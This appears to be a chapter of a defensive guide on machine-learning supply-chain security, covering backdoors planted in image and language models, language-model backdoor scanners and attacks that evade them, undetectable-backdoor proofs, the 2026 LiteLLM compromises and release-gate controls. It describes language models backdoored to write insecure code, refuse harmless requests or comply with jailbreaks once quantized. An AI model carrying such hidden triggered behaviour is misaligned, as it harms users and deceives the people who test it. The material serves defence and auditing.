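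| NAD | Fine-tuning on clean data, guided by a second model | The targeted attack on ResNet50 still worked 99.1% of the time |
| CLP | Pruning | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Isolating suspicious samples and unlearning them | Left the backdoor in place; accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says the scans came back clean because they were run before the backdoor became active. Yang and colleagues also ran the three detectors on the adapted models, with the border in place, and the detectors still missed most of them. Scanning the adapted version is necessary but may not be enough.

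In the experiment, one clue a buyer could use was the backdoored ResNet50's lower accuracy on its original task, 72.0% against 76.2% for the clean model. On the new task, the backdoored model scored 91.0% after adaptation, against 51.6% for the clean one, because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. A supplier would probably take the higher score on the new task as a reason to choose the tampered model.

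The attack works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows the publisher's instructions for matching old labels to new ones, and if the attacker knows roughly what the task is. When the researchers prepared the attack with photographs of faces and the victim wanted to classify animals and vehicles, the trigger worked 79% of the time, but ordinary accuracy was only 11.5%, so nobody would have deployed the model. None of the tests used medical scans. The X-ray supplier in the earlier examples could also retrain the weights instead of adding a border, and the main results don't show whether BadBone would still work after that. Help Net Security says researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

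### A backdoor that appears when the model is compressed

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A hospital that runs its assistant on its own computers will probably use a quantized version, often in the GGUF format.

An attacker can hide malicious behavior that appears only after a model is quantized, which rounds its weights. Suppose, to simplify, that quantization rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, so 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can train a malicious model, work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value, and retrain within those limits until the full-precision model behaves well. When someone else quantizes the model, its weights round to the same values as the original malicious model's, so the malicious behavior returns.

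GGUF's popular "k-quant" methods are harder to attack because they choose the rounding scale for a whole block of weights together. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) got around this by estimating the limits from the rounding error. The table gives their results from attacking five GGUF formats, one at a time, on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights.

| Scenario | Original model | Tampered, full precision | Tampered, quantized |
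|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.7% to 100% | 13.5% to 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% to 1.7% | 21.7% to 29.3% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% to 0.7% | 48.5% to 86.9% |

One set of backdoored models targeted nine quantization formats at once. The gap between full precision and the worst quantized version reached 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 30.1 for refusals and 85.0 for mentions of McDonald's. In a separate test, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights complied with 8% of jailbreak attempts at full precision and 93.7% after quantization.

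As with BadBone, the tampered download looked like an improvement. A buyer who tested whether the full-precision model wrote secure code would have preferred it to the original.

Converting a downloaded model in-house protects against a dishonest converter but not against this attack, which assumes an honest person does the quantizing. Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization restored the original level of code security in the tests, but the right amount differed between models, and too much made the model worse.

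### Scanners for language models

The scanner with the clearest published error rates comes from Microsoft. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs of a backdoor:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable.
- It tends to repeat the examples that the attacker used to train it when someone prompts it with the special markers from its chat template.
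- Parts of the trigger, or damaged versions of it, often work too.

The scanner gets the model to leak memorized text, looks for suspicious phrases in it, and ranks them by how strongly they produce signs of a backdoor. It requires access to the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) that had a backdoor producing a fixed answer, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 13. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the result is limited evidence of how well the scanner would work on the largest models in use.

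The scanner did less well when the backdoor made models write insecure code, which takes a different form each time. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six such models. In the hospital assistant, a backdoor that always opens the same payment request would be easier to find than one that subtly changes summaries.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's usual behavior but not the hidden behavior. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations still differ.

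In all eight backdoored models the researchers tested, prompts with the trigger stood out clearly from ordinary ones. Related prompts often stood out too, which helps a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger. In one model, the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and general prompts about Harry Potter ranked at or near the top. The test was easier than a real audit, though, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

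The method gives the reviewer a ranking to investigate, and even a clean model will have something at the top. It also needs a clean reference model. If the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related prompts, ordinary prompts won't lead the reviewer to it. All the tested models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

Haselhorst and colleagues also checked one of their backdoors for the memorized text that Microsoft's scanner relies on and found only weak evidence of it. Microsoft's scanner is therefore better suited to triggers that are fixed strings, and their method to triggers that depend on meaning. Because each can miss backdoors that the other finds, a hospital with the resources to run both should do so.

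An attacker who knows about a scanner can train against it. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor. The strongest version pushed the Harry Potter prompts from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. The result is encouraging, although it comes from a single backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, which separated triggered behavior from normal behavior with a score above 0.99 out of 1. Such a probe can raise an alarm once a trigger arrives, but it can't find the trigger before the model is released.

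Other evidence is limited. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested its detector on 40 responses from one model, half of them with a known trigger. Even if a detector caught all 20 triggered responses, it could still miss about 14% of similar ones.

### What the impossibility result proves

Better scanners may not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor and sells applicants a way to get their loans approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they request. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors of this kind cannot be detected by any algorithm that runs in a practical amount of time.

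The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works with any classifier. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A company training a model for a bank could add a signature checker to it, so that an application with a valid signature hidden in its details gets the company's chosen answer. Without the key, the bank can't find even one application on which the tampered and original models disagree. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

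A bank that can only query the model cannot detect this backdoor. If it can inspect the network, it might notice the signature checker, which the researchers did not try to hide.

The second construction stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. The proof covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. For one kind, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that a faint pattern planted in a few dimensions of random data is hard to find.

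The scanners above have found many backdoors, and these results don't show that every backdoor is undetectable. They also don't show that someone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model, whose training changes the starting weights many times. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their second kind of backdoor would survive such training. They prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further training doesn't change it, but a supplier that tried to fine-tune all the network's weights would notice that the network learned nothing.

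*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* narrows the threat further. An attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples can't install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard to learn, because the training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

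In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's either rose together or both stayed at chance. For a hospital, the argument's weak point is its assumption that the defender already has samples of the trigger, because a hospital usually has none before an attack.

To limit the company's control over training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client such as the bank could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company followed the algorithm, although such proofs take a lot of computation. The bank can also make the inputs less precise, for instance by rounding loan amounts to the nearest $100. This would destroy a signal hidden in the last two digits, but an attacker who expects the rounding can hide a larger signal elsewhere.

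### Why ten thousand clean tests prove so little

Suppose a hospital tests its assistant on 10,000 ordinary letters and finds no failures. If the true failure rate on such letters is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on fewer than 0.03% of similar letters.

Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that responds to three specific words in a row, chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 125 trillion possible sequences. If each test contained one random sequence, the chance of hitting the trigger in 10,000 tests would be about one in 12.5 billion. If each test were instead a 500-word letter, the 10,000 letters would contain about 5 million sequences, raising the chance to about one in 25 million.

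The hospital would have seen the same clean result with or without a backdoor, so the result is almost no evidence against one. The 0.03% bound is still correct, but only for letters like those in the test. An attacker's letters are different because every one contains the trigger.

Real backdoors may be easier to trigger by chance than this. Microsoft found that in some models a single piece of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different words could also activate one. If any one of the three words worked alone, 10,000 random three-word tests would have about an 83% chance of including at least one of them. But the hospital can't rely on this, because *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that spreads several trigger words across different parts of the prompt and activates only when all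 of them are present, which makes accidental discovery much less likely.

### What to test and when to insist on a known origin

The reviewer should test the version that will be deployed, after adaptation and quantization, on the software that will run it. If the hospital later switches from a 4-bit to a 5-bit version, it should test the 5-bit version as a new model.

For quantized models, the most useful test is to run the same prompts through the full-precision and quantized versions and compare specific behaviors, such as refusals, insecure code and responses to harmful requests. A general benchmark isn't enough. In one of Egashira and colleagues' tests of an attack triggered by 4-bit quantization, the share of secure code fell from 99.9% to 20.0%, while the score on a broad knowledge exam fell only from 65.7% to 64.6%, which looks like normal compression loss. This attack is fairly easy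 to catch because ordinary prompts reveal the damage once the model is quantized.

An adapted image model also needs tests with possible triggers. The X-ray supplier can add small squares and marks to different parts of its scans and check whether the predictions shift toward one label. This would have exposed BadBone's white square on the adapted model, but it wouldn't expose a trigger the supplier didn't try.

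Because of that gap, choosing the right model matters more than choosing the right scanner when outsiders can supply inputs and one wrong output could do serious harm. All three example systems meet both conditions. A model has a known origin if the reviewer can say who trained it and on what data, and can get the file directly from them.

The bank can train its fraud scorer itself, with its own random numbers. The X-ray supplier can start from the original developer's release instead of a stranger's version that performs surprisingly well on chest scans, though it may have to accept lower accuracy at first and do more training. The hospital probably can't train a language model, so it should take the original developer's weights, quantize them itself, and run the comparison and both kinds of scanner.

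An honest developer may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. But a known origin makes it much less likely that an attacker controlled the weights, the architecture or the random numbers, which is where the best-hidden backdoors come from. If the reviewer can't establish the origin of a model for one of these uses, a clean scan isn't enough to justify approving it.

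## Protecting the build pipeline and deciding whether to release a model

A bank that trains its own fraud-scoring model knows the model's origin only if nobody interfered with the build pipeline, which includes data scientists' notebooks, the training computers, the storage for finished files and the model registry. An intruder in the pipeline can tamper with a model even if its documented origin looks legitimate.

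### What a data scientist's login can open

Companies pay IBM's X-Force Red team to break into their systems and report how it did so. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes seven attacks from that work. All seven rely on valid credentials, often obtained by phishing or found in an exposed file, so the intruder doesn't need a software flaw.

In one attack, an intruder started with a phishing email and reached a data scientist's workstation, where they found a login for Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's training platform. A notebook on the platform contained the password for MLflow, a program that tracks training runs and keeps a model registry. With that password, the intruder could list the registered models and download their files.

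A second route used the code. The intruder found an access token on a shared drive, used it to change a project file, and waited for the company's automation to fetch the file and run it on Amazon's SageMaker platform. That gave the intruder control of the training computer. Hawkins notes that such computers often hold credentials for other systems, including the large data stores that supply training data. At the bank in the earlier examples, an intruder with this access might be able to edit dispute outcomes directly, without opening accounts and making test payments.

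A model registry entry often just points to files in cloud storage, so an intruder may be able to replace an approved model's file without editing the registry. This is perhaps the most important attack for a reviewer to consider. On SageMaker, the intruder needed write access to the storage but only read access to the registry. The replacement file could run hostile code when loaded, while the registry still listed the same approved version. A reviewer who checks only who can edit the registry will miss this attack. Once a hospital deploys the replacement file, the intruder may also be able to read the scans that doctors submit.

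Hawkins provides a search of the platform's logs for any single account that lists, downloads and then uploads models within 24 hours. A data scientist repairing a model does the same things, so the search will produce false alarms unless ordinary accounts are blocked from writing to production storage.

These accounts show what a skilled team could do at some of IBM's clients. They don't include the number of clients that stopped the team, and IBM sells the testing.

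Software flaws can also expose credentials. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests to many companies' language models, so it often stores the keys to all of them. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a high-severity flaw in how it logged guardrails, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. If a customer's guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could copy the user's access key into its logs in plain text. Anyone allowed to read the logs could then use the key. Requests kept working normally, and LiteLLM lists the duration of the problem as unknown.

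Hawkins and Thompson report in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* that Azure Machine Learning had a similar flaw, CVE-2023-23382, which wrote credentials in plain text to some file shares and storage areas. A hospital should therefore restrict access to its pipeline's logs as tightly as access to its passwords.

### The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Attackers compromised LiteLLM's own releases twice in 2026. On March 24, they uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline that attackers had already compromised. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash. The attackers apparently used stolen credentials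 to upload their packages to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline.

The packages searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but an alert from NHS Digital (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost exactly three hours after the upload. A hospital checking its own records should use the longer period. LiteLLM itself warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00.

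LiteLLM then stopped releases for a week, brought in outside investigators and rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and short-lived credentials, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the company began signing its container images (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run) and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish releases.

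On October 21, attackers got a malicious version through the rebuilt pipeline. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a key exposed in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarizes their account, and IT-Administrator adds details of the final steps:

1. On May 27, someone put a configuration file in a public code repository. It contained the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. Staff noticed and flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked this one.
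2. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and take an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account.
3. With the owner's access, the attacker ran jobs that stole similar tokens from two engineers.
4. The attacker turned off the protection on the release code and changed it to fetch the program from "Berri-AI/litellm". The real repository is "BerriAI/litellm".
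5. One stolen token started the release, another approved it, and the third deleted the logs.

Reports published the day after the attack said the tokens had come from log files, which LiteLLM believed at the time. The company has since warned that its early updates contained mistakes and calls Jensen and Wang's account the definitive one.

LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the bad package stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes and was available through the container images for longer. The malicious code ran every time Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. The official source code for that version on GitHub was clean, so customers could not have found the malware by reading it before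 installing the package.

Neither attack is known to have altered a model, but an intruder with stolen cloud keys can use the routes that Hawkins describes. The March attack also had a wide reach. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

### Controls that limit an intruder

An account that trains models shouldn't also be able to approve them or write to the storage that production reads. With this separation, an intruder who steals a data scientist's login can get into the training environment but can't use that login to replace the deployed model.

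LiteLLM's October release required approval from two people, but the attacker used the owner's token to get both engineers' tokens. A second approval helps only if stealing one person's credentials doesn't make it easier to steal the other's. The bank could require each approver to touch a physical security key for every release, which an intruder can't do with a token copied from a server. It should also prevent any one person, including the owner of the code account, from turning off the release protections.

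Credentials for a training job should expire when the job ends. LiteLLM had adopted short-lived credentials for its pipeline, but the experimental platform beside it held the owner's token with full access. The key to that platform was still valid 136 days after the key became public, so the inventory of credentials has to include prototypes. Short lifetimes don't protect against an intruder who is inside the job while it runs.

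Each job should run in a fresh environment, with permission to read one dataset and write to one temporary folder. Security scanners need the same restrictions. A scanner has to read the files it checks, but it doesn't need the credentials used to publish a release.

Training jobs rarely need the open internet, so the pipeline can block outbound traffic except to a short list of internal services. This would have disrupted the remote connections in X-Force's attacks. The list has to name exact destinations. The March malware sent stolen data to models.litellm.cloud, which the attackers chose to look like LiteLLM's own address. A rule that allowed any address containing "litellm" would have let the data through. Allowing traffic to all of a cloud provider's storage leaves a similar gap, because an intruder can rent storage from the same provider.

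The pipeline should pin its software packages by exact version and hash, as the X-ray supplier does with downloaded models. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected by the March attack because its builders had pinned the packages in it. In October, the container image itself was malicious, and so was the image tagged "latest". A hospital that had pinned an earlier image by its hash would have been safe.

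Pinned software keeps its old flaws until someone updates it. A bank could wait three days before accepting any new version, which would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases because PyPI removed them within hours. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, with a person checking each one.

### Confidential computing and its known attacks

A hospital can encrypt its scans in storage, but a training job has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing uses processor features to shield a running job's memory from the rest of the machine and from the people who operate it. The processor also signs a statement of which software it loaded. The hospital can withhold the key to its scans until it has checked that the statement matches the software it approved.

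The feature began on ordinary processors. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) notes that Nvidia now supports it on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the graphics processors that do most training.

Researchers have broken this protection more than once. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, exploited the way Intel processors run instructions ahead of time. It read secrets from protected memory, including the keys that sign the processor's statements. Intel issued fixes. TEE.fail, published in 2025, used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems and showed that the keys could also undermine Nvidia's protection. With such a key, a dishonest operator could run the hospital's job on an unprotected machine and send back a statement that the machine was protected.

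TEE.fail requires physical access to a server, so a data center technician could carry it out, but a remote attacker with a stolen password couldn't. Confidential computing does little to stop the remote attacker. If the data scientist's login is enough to get a malicious training script approved, the processor will run the script and correctly report that it did. The hospital gains most from confidential computing when it sends identifiable scans to an outside company's computers and is worried about that company's staff.

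### Hashes, signatures, attestations and bills of materials

None of these controls guarantees a clean pipeline, so the bank or hospital also needs a release gate, which is a set of checks that a model version must pass before anyone can deploy it. These checks use four kinds of evidence.

The simplest integrity check for a model file is a hash, which shows whether the file has changed but not who made it. An intruder who can replace a model can often replace the hash published beside it.

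A digital signature addresses that problem. The signer uses a private key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes, but not whether that person was entitled to use the key.

Signing only the weights leaves a model's other files open to changes, such as the swapped labels described earlier. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a model signing tool that hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. If any listed file changes, verification fails.

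The tool can use Sigstore, a free signing service, so signers don't have to store a private key for years. The signer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, signs the file, and leaves a record in a public log. LiteLLM switched to this "keyless" method in November 2026.

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made or tested an artifact. In-toto, a common format, puts the artifact's hash in the same signed statement as the claims about the artifact, so nobody can move a good test result to a different model. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what a build's attestation should contain and how well the build system should protect it. At level 1, the builder only has to provide a record of the build. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds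 from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own code.

An attestation is useful only if someone compares it with what they expected. According to Help Net Security, the build records for LiteLLM's October image listed "Berri-AI/litellm" as the source. A customer who checked only the signature would have accepted the image, but an automatic check of the listed source against the correct repository name would have rejected it.

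A bill of materials lists a system's components in a form that software can search. When LiteLLM announced that version 1.107.0 was malicious, a bank with a bill of materials for each model could have found the affected systems in minutes. CycloneDX and SPDX are the leading formats. The machine learning form of CycloneDX can include a model card, which describes the model's intended use, training data and test results. SPDX 3.0 has separate fields for models and datasets and can link a model to the data used to train and test it.

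Both formats record whatever the supplier enters. If the supplier of the X-ray classifier doesn't know what data the base model's developer used, the bill of materials will have a gap there, which a reviewer should prefer to a guess.

### What it costs to authenticate large files

A model file could be swapped at any time while the model is in use, so ideally the file is checked every time it loads. This is slow for large models. Gan and Ghodsi found that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on a powerful workstation's CPU. At the same rate, a 140 GB model would take about seven minutes.

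Ordinary hashing is slow because each step depends on the one before it. *Sentry* instead hashes the model's weights on the GPU using a Merkle tree. The program splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. For GPT2-XL, this was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU.

That figure comes from SHA-3, a hash method that ordinary processors run slowly. With SHA-256, which many processors have special circuits for, the same GPU was 1.1 to 30 times as fast, depending on the model and how the program arranged the work. A Merkle tree gives a different result from an ordinary hash of the same file, so the signer and the verifier have to use the same method.

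*Sentry* uses another method for datasets, because training programs shuffle their records and often combine several sources. It hashes each record separately and adds the hashes. In a toy version that keeps only the last two digits of the sum, records with hashes of 17, 42 and 88 give 47 in any order, and adding a record with a hash of 30 changes the total to 77. The bank could then add a week's payments to the fraud scorer's training data without hashing the old ones again.

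The X-ray supplier probably doesn't need any of this for its model. ResNet152, an image model in the same tests, is 270 MB and would take less than a second to hash even at GPT2-XL's slowest rate, so the supplier has no good reason to skip the check.

### The 2026 proposal for attested pipelines

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that combines these kinds of evidence. It is a four-page position paper and reports no results.

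One approach divides the evidence about a model into training claims and release claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs of a training run. Release claims cover the finished model's identity, file format, embedded code, scan results, test results and required permissions. A release gate checks the claims against the model's hash, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In an example walkthrough, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists what would allow its release, such as a safer format or a signed record of origin.

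Quarantining models with missing evidence is sensible, but it could affect many of them, because few public models come with a full set of signed claims. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how much work this would add for reviewers, including false alarms on clean models.

They propose measuring success by the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score, so the figure means little without the number of harmless models it stopped. They also acknowledge that the gate may not detect subtle backdoors.

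### The X-ray classifier at the gate

The table applies the proposal's three outcomes to an invented release of the X-ray classifier. The supplier runs the gate before release, and a hospital can repeat most of its checks before installing the classifier.

| Claim | Evidence | Signer | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are the files the build produced | Manifest with a hash of every file | Build service | Block |
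| The build used the approved code | Repository, commit and build script | Build service | Block |
| The base model is the one that passed intake | Publisher, commit and hashes | Intake reviewer | Block |
| The training scans and labels are the approved version | Dataset hash and approval record | Head of labelling | Block |
| The software matches the pinned list | Bill of materials and container hash | Build service | Block if different; quarantine if a listed component has a newly reported flaw |
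| File checks found nothing suspicious | Scan report, including any file marked "not checked" | Security team | Quarantine; block if the scan finds hostile code |
| The classifier performs as intended | Results on scans kept out of training | Validation team | Block |
| Backdoor tests found no trigger | Test report for the final version | Security reviewer | Quarantine |
| Someone outside the model's team approved the release | Approval tied to the manifest's hash | Release owner | Block |

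The gate has to calculate the hashes itself and confirm that every report refers to the same ones. Otherwise a developer could test one version and release another, perhaps by accident. The gate should also accept each claim only from the signer listed for it, because a validation result signed by the build service doesn't show that the validators saw the model.

### Three attacks on the gate

If an intruder replaces the weights file in storage after the supplier has approved the release, as X-Force did, the new file won't match the manifest. If the intruder also edits the manifest, the manifest's signature will fail verification. These checks protect the hospital only if they run after the swap, so the hospital's server should verify the files whenever it loads the model. If the server checks the file on disk and then reads it again to load it, an intruder could still swap the file in the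 brief time between the two reads. The server can prevent this by reading the file into memory once, then hashing and loading that copy.

A stolen signing key is more serious, because an intruder with the build service's key can sign a tampered model and a false record of its origin. The gate will still block the release, because the validation team and the reviewers haven't signed anything for that model. The intruder would have to steal their keys too, or get the tampered model into the normal queue and hope it passes the tests, as a model with a well-made backdoor might.

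If every signature goes into a public log, the supplier can detect the use of a stolen signing key by looking for entries that don't match its own builds. Recovery is awkward because customers need a trustworthy way to learn the new key. LiteLLM replaced its image signing key on October 23 but didn't add the new key's fingerprint to its incident post until October 30. Keyless signing leaves no long-term key to steal, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the attacker was running LiteLLM's real pipeline and could have obtained a valid certificate through it.

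The gate is weakest against a corrupted training job. Suppose the job hashes the approved scans, and an intruder then adds 50 marked scans to the copy in memory. The training program produces a model with a backdoor. The build service hashes the finished model and signs a record that lists the correct repository, commit and dataset. Every signature is valid, and unlike LiteLLM's build records, this record contains no wrong name.

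The backdoor tests are the only check before this model reaches the hospital, and they may miss the trigger. The supplier therefore has to make the model harder to corrupt, by training it on a fresh machine that accepts no remote logins and can't reach the internet. For a top-tier model, the supplier could also have a second team retrain the classifier on separate machines.

### Why retraining rarely gives the same weights

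Building ordinary software again on a second machine can reveal that the first was corrupted. If two teams compile the same code with the same tools and get identical files, an intruder could have altered those files only by corrupting both machines in the same way. Model training can seldom be checked with such a simple comparison.

Training the same model twice can give different results, mainly because of rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run. Training repeats these sums millions of times, so tiny differences grow. Different GPUs or library versions can also change the result, as can random choices such as the starting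 weights and the order of the scans.

Developers can fix the random choices made during training and use slower settings that force calculations to run in a consistent order. Repeating the training on identical hardware and software can then produce identical weights. The supplier should take these steps for a small model if the delay is tolerable. An auditor with different hardware usually can't reproduce the exact weights.

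The auditor then has to compare the models' behavior, which takes more than one training run. Suppose five clean retrainings miss between 74 and 86 of 1,000 urgent scans, and the supplier's signed model misses 81. The signed model falls within the normal range, but a clean test result doesn't rule out a backdoor. If each run takes three days on eight GPUs at $3 an hour per GPU, the five runs cost $8,640 and take 15 days one after another. Most auditors could not retrain a large language model even once.

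The audit takes less computation if the supplier saves intermediate copies of the weights during training. The auditor picks a few stretches of training at random, repeats each from its starting copy, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. If an intruder corrupted 5 of 100 stretches, repeating 10 would have about a 42% chance of including at least one corrupted stretch. The auditor has to allow for rounding differences, so a patient intruder could keep each change within that allowance.

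### Vendor models with hidden weights

A hospital may build an assistant on a language model that runs on the vendor's computers. The hospital never receives the weights, so it can't hash them, scan them or search them for a backdoor. The vendor could publish a signed hash, but the hospital couldn't tell whether the hashed weights produced the answers it received.

The hospital can at least ask the vendor for a fixed, dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the newest one. It must then trust the vendor to keep that version unchanged. The vendor may still change the filters or other software around the model, so the contract should specify exactly what stays the same.

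The hospital can check the promise with a fixed set of behavioral tests. It might write 500 invented letters, with no real patient data, and run them every week through the same settings that staff use. If a change affects 1% of such letters, the set has a 99% chance of including at least one affected letter. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is only 39%. The wording of the answers will vary even when nothing has changed, so the hospital should count outcomes such as refusals, missing medicines and unrequested tool calls. A rise from 12 refusals to 15 could easily be chance, but a rise to 30 would justify calling the vendor.

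The tests should record cost and speed as well as answers. In July 2026, LiteLLM released a version that mishandled some requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to models hosted by Amazon. LiteLLM blamed its own code and a "poorly documented change" in how new Claude models and Claude Code used system messages. Daily spending rose to two or three times its usual level for the customers who reported the problem, but the answers stayed correct, so tests that checked only the answers would have missed it.

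The episode also shows that the gateway in front of a vendor model can change even when the model is pinned. The hospital controls the gateway, the instructions it gives the model and the list of tools the assistant can use, and all three should go through the normal release gate.

The hospital should use its contract with the vendor to cover what tests can't. It should ask for notice before the vendor changes or withdraws a version, enough time to test the replacement, prompt warning of security incidents, and access to independent security reports. It should also have the right to end the contract if the vendor refuses to explain a change. A small hospital may not be able to negotiate these terms, but it can still limit the harm by having a person check the assistant's output before any payment goes through, and by choosing another product if the vendor won't offer versions that stay fixed.

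### Emergency releases

Sometimes a model has to be released before the full release review is complete. For example, if a fraud ring finds a weakness in a bank's fraud-scoring model on a Friday evening, the fraud losses during a two-day review of the updated model could outweigh the benefit of the review.

The October attack on LiteLLM shows what can go wrong when a team loosens its rules for speed. Earlier that week, the company had changed who could approve a release so that two engineers could send customers daily fixes. Previously, it had allowed only the account tied to the office laptop to approve releases, but under the new rule any two engineers could do so. By then the attacker had been inside the company's systems for more than a week and needed only stolen tokens to meet the new rule.

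In an emergency, the bank should therefore shorten the slow tests and keep the identity checks unchanged. Checking hashes, signatures, the source repository and the second approval takes minutes, even at night. A full validation report or a search for backdoors can take days, and the bank can postpone that work if it limits the new model to the powers suggested earlier for unreviewed models.

In an emergency, the safest model to release is usually an older version that has already passed the release gate. The bank should keep the last approved version ready to load and practice switching back to it. Switching back won't help if the fraud ring is exploiting a weakness that the old version shares. In that case, a temporary rule outside the model, such as a block on gift card purchases from new accounts, may be quicker and easier to check than new weights.

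If nobody completes the postponed tests within, say, three working days, the pipeline should automatically return to the last approved version. The security reviewer should also investigate what caused the emergency, since an attacker who knows the bank relaxes its checks during emergencies has a reason to create one.

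## Defending a running model against manipulated inputs

The release gate controls which model is deployed, but outsiders still choose much of its input. A thief chooses the payment that a fraud model screens, and anyone can send a hospital a letter that its model may process. These attackers don't need to plant a trigger before deployment, because every trained model gets some inputs wrong and they only have to find an error that benefits them.

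### Evasion as a search

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, treat evasion as a search. Let x be the original input, y its correct label, M the model and d the change. The attacker wants the cheapest d that meets two conditions:

- M(x + d) ≠ y, so the model gets the altered input wrong.
- x + d obeys T, the rules that every real input has to satisfy.

Ben-Tov and colleagues give the attacker a budget B and accept any change d to the input with Cost(d) ≤ B. Checking this limit is easier than finding the minimum cost.

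An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how to change an input to raise the model's error. The standard method, projected gradient descent, computes how a slight change to each part of the input would affect that error. It then moves every part slightly in the direction that raises the error, reduces the total change if it exceeds the allowed limit, and repeats.

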